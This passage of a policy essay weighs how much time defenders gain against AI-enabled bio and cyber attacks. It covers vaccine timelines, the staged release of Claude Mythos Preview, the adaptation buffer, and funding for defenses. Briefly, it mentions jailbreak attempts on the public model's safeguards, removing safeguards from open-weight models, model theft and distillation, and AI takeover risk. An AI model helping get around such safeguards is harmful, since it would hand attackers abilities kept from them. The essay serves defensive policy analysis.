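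CEPI agreed in December 2025 to provide up to $54 million for the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, so the American decision did not end the project. But CEPI can't replace the whole American budget. The 2025 decisions reduced spending on the early trials that could save the most time later, while AI was lowering the cost of design, which was already the cheapest step.

### A drug that AI found

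The drug rentosertib shows how long the later steps can take without an emergency. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company's AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule to use against it. Insilico had a candidate by February 2021, after about 18 months of work that would often have taken three or four years.

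In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could exhale about 98 milliliters more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This was encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that the final stage of trials began on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

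If that is right, the drug will have taken ten to eleven years from the start of the project, and the part that AI did will have taken only about a year and a half. An AI that found the molecule in an afternoon would shorten the whole process by roughly 15%. Better AI could also choose molecules that fail less often. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a higher success rate would produce more treatments even if each one took just as long.

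Trials can go faster in epidemics because patients fall ill and recover, or die, within weeks. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the plan. On June 16, 89 days after that first enrollment, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals could use the drug at once because pharmacies already stocked it. An AI that picked out promising existing drugs for such a trial could save more time than one that invented a new molecule, if one of the existing drugs worked.

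### The attacker's timetable

Attackers also have slow work to do. Microsoft describes access to DNA as only one part of a "long chain of events" in any biological attack. Much of the rest is laboratory work, and a good plan from an AI doesn't make organisms grow faster. IFP expects AI to let many more people do sophisticated biological work, but they will still need equipment, materials and time.

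Delays hurt the defender more than the attacker, though. An attacker needs no volunteers, regulatory approval or public trust, and can work in secret for as long as it takes. Most of the work on a vaccine begins only when doctors notice the first patients. An attacker who prepares for two years therefore still has the advantage over a defender who needs 100 days but starts when the germ is already spreading. A contagious germ also copies itself in the people it infects, while factories have to make every dose of vaccine. Anything that slows the spread, including the filters and lamps in Buterin's proposal, gives vaccine makers more time.

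IFP makes a similar case for DNA screening. It considers vaccines and other medical defenses the long-term solution but expects them to take years even with AI, and wants screening to hold off attackers in the meantime. Screening can also give a warning, since under the new American rule suspicious orders go to authorities such as the FBI, possibly long before an attacker has anything to release.

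Suppose investigators learn in this way which germ somebody is working on, six months before its release. Moderna began its main trial on day 196, so at that pace 180 days would be enough to design a vaccine, make the first batch and get through most of the early trials. The main trial of the new vaccine couldn't measure protection until people started catching the disease, so regulators would have to decide whether to authorize it based only on antibody levels and animal tests.

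## Holding back a model to give defenders time

AI companies can give software defenders time to prepare by letting them use a new model before the public can. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing.

### The first 63 days

Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Few power, water or healthcare companies were in this first group. Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations, including some in those industries, but not until June 2, 56 days after the launch (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

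A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions. The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. The partners therefore kept their head start in hacking ability after the 63 days, for as long as the safeguards worked.

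Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both versions, so defenders lost the newer model along with everyone else. Both became available again on July 1. In October, Anthropic expanded its program for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla had fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Companies have good reason not to disclose flaws they haven't fixed, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the partners became in those nine weeks.

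The value of the head start also depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead of the trend. On these estimates, the model Anthropic held back was roughly four months ahead of GPT-5.5.

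Most of the tests measured how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

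If Epoch is right, Anthropic chose a sensible ability to restrict, because defenders could already find many flaws with public models and attackers stood to gain most from better exploits. But some of the partners' success would then have come from searching harder, which other organizations could have done without Mythos Preview.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

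Toner offers holding a model back temporarily as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government might be able to watch the few data centers that can train the newest model, but it can't watch everyone who could run the equivalent of a model from two years ago, perhaps on a gaming chip in a laptop. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

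In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. People can make harmful uses harder, defend against them, or repair the damage afterward. Repair is easy to neglect, but a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is much less vulnerable to ransom demands, however the attackers got in.

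Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did, or researchers can predict the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Prediction doesn't require anyone to keep a secret. Work on the new encryption started early because of a similar forecast about quantum computers.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release. Several dangerous abilities could also arrive at once. Toner is writing about people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that tried to take over. Kokotajlo's main concern was that kind of AI.

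### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer has certainly ended once an open-weight model has the ability, because anyone can download its parameters, remove its safeguards and keep a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that in mid-2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

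The institute tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A long attack requires planning as well as technical skill, and the tests can't show which of the two limited GLM-5.2. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

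Other estimates are similar:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, as of October.
- Lyptus Research measured about 5.7 months on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder, a news site.
- Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at four months on average since January 2026.

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

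If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026, counting from April 7. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match a jump that large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the old trend, so if open models stay the same distance behind that trend, they will need about seven more months, and the equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, which overlaps with the later estimate.

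At least one dangerous skill spread sooner. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from nearly half of 18 recent Firefox patches. On October 29, 205 days after Mythos Preview's launch, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits from security fixes for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests may not have been equally hard, but they suggest that defenders had less than seven months before another model gained this skill.

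Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, cost $1.19. For an attacker who targets thousands of organizations, a lower price may matter more than using a model that is a few months closer to the best one.

The NCSC's report of attackers using cheap open models in autumn 2026 is consistent with this. Martin adds that the agency named Artex as the hacking software attracting the most attention. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and didn't need a model like Mythos Preview to do it. Holding that model back could not have stopped them, because defenders' extra time to prepare for the simpler skills the attackers used had already run out.

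### Which defenses fit inside it

The table compares a six-month buffer, toward the upper end of AISI's range, with the times from earlier cases. The last column shows how far ahead of the dangerous ability's first appearance people would have to start.

| Defense | Time needed | Start before the ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Browser update | Days after its release | Not necessary |
| Server patch | Median of 43 days to install | Not necessary, if owners install it |
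| Encryption change | Under 7 months planned by Anthropic and OpenAI; 12 years for SHA-1 on the web | Up to 1 month; 11.5 years |
| Controller replacement | 15 to 25 years, if owners wait until the old ones wear out | 14.5 to 24.5 years |
| Vaccine | 19 months from the design of Moderna's Covid vaccine until half of Americans had completed a first course of any Covid vaccine | 13 months |

The first two rows leave out the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch. Calif took 12 days to find a way to attack PHP, and PHP's developers took another 71 to release a patch. If owners then need 43 days to install it, the total is 126 days, slightly more than four months. A difficult server flaw can therefore use up the whole buffer at the low end of AISI's range, and installation often takes longer than 43 days, which is the median.

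Even a Firefox update can reach users too late, because the browser is open source and its developers may publish a fix in the code before shipping it. Epoch AI could therefore test GLM-5.3 on fixes that had not yet shipped. Giving Mozilla a better model earlier helps it find flaws, but doesn't remove the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. Mozilla would have to ship fixes sooner after publishing them, or keep them private until they ship.

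Replacing industrial controllers would take longer than any plausible buffer. But putting filters in front of 1,000 old ones took ten months in the earlier example, so the owner would need to start only four months early to finish in time. Vaccine makers can similarly test designs for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Both can do this slow work without knowing exactly which attack will come.

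The table also assumes that every defender can use the whole buffer. Organizations that Anthropic invited on June 2 had already missed 56 days of it. If the buffer lasts four months, they had about 66 days left, enough for a typical server patch but very little else.

### Who gets the time, and what can cut it short

Early access favors large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". The first group was larger than that, but most of the launch partners did fit that description. Choosing large companies protects the most users per invitation. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, every customer who installs the update is protected without needing the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organizations it added in June, a major attack could affect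 more than 100 million people.

Holding back a model does much less for a water company that has to find its own forgotten connections and change its own settings. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Open models can help those that Anthropic leaves out. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument, because Hugging Face has many AI engineers and so is not much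 like a hospital.

Withholding a model also works only until someone else has a similar one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that whoever finds a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has spotted it. The PHP flaws support this, since several teams found the same weakness within two weeks. If others are likely to find a flaw soon, that is a reason to give its maintainers the best tools immediately, but a much weaker reason to give those tools to everyone, because attackers would gain too.

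If a competitor independently develops an equally capable model and releases it without safeguards, defenders lose the extra time Anthropic gives them by holding back its own. A government could require every company to wait, and American officials have moved in that direction. Lawfare criticizes their process for its unknown standards and contested legal authority, and doubts that it will reliably improve safety. It also warns that rules about releases don't cover the dangers of models that companies use internally, including those withheld from release.

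Models can leak or be copied as well. Anthropic has caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude, which means training a competing model on its answers. Theft of a model's parameters would be worse than imperfect safeguards, because the thief would have the whole model and nobody could take it back. Attackers can also try to get around the public version's safeguards with prompts. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders whom Anthropic had offered rewards found no universal way to do this with Fable 5, but AISI made progress toward one in a short initial trial. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such methods completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. Imperfect safeguards can still lengthen the buffer, since defenders who need 43 days to install a patch benefit from every extra week.

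A different objection is that defenders may do nothing with the time. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) recalls that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Yet the attackers that autumn still succeeded by exploiting familiar weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

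Organizations act on warnings when they have money and control their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their encryption plans forward by years after finding the weaknesses themselves. A small hospital may agree with the same warning but have no budget to act on it until next year.

### Paying before a crisis

Often nobody pays for a protection because its benefit is split among many organizations. Suppose *n* organizations would each gain *b* a year from a protection that costs *C*. The protection is worthwhile for the group if *n* × *b* is greater than *C*, but no single organization will buy it unless *b* alone is greater than *C*. For example, if 10,000 companies use a free software library and its flaws cost each of them $100 a year, removing the flaws is worth $1 million a year. A programmer could remove them for $300,000, but no company would pay that much to save itself $100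 a year.

One solution is for a government or foundation to pay on everyone's behalf. Germany's government-funded Sovereign Tech Agency pays developers to maintain important open-source software, which has included PHP. Maintenance suits this kind of funding because it never produces a finished product that someone could sell.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it donated $4 million to open-source security. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million for two programs that help maintainers, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, 25 times as much. The credits could pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, and they cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own product. Even so, the donations look too small relative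 to the credits, because the project's progress soon depended on how fast people could check and fix what the model had found. Divided among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, $4 million is about $5,900 each, enough to pay an engineer who costs $200,000 a year for roughly a week and a half.

A government can promise to buy manufactured goods before they exist. In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer agrees to a price and a quantity, provided that the product meets a set standard. The manufacturer can then borrow money and build a factory without worrying that demand will disappear, and the buyer pays nothing if the product fails. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to such a commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of children in poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for the first part of their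 supply and agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50.

The same contract could work for Buterin's air filters, because a laboratory can measure how much air a filter cleans. A contract for a vaccine against an unknown germ is harder to write, because nobody can specify the product yet. A government can instead pay a factory to stay ready, much as a city pays firefighters between fires. It has to keep paying in years without an outbreak, and the American cuts to mRNA projects in 2025 show how easily a government can stop.

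Lawmakers can also set a deadline and make the manufacturer bear the cost. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell software or connected devices to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Its main duties apply from December 2027. A company that fixes a flaw in an open-source component must share the fix with the component's maintainers, so some companies that benefit from free software will have to contribute work to it. The law largely exempts volunteers, which is sensible because the threat of a fine would be more likely to make them abandon a project than fix it.

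Deadlines work best when the people who have to meet them can afford the work. The American telephone carriers finished few of their replacement projects until Congress had fully funded those projects.
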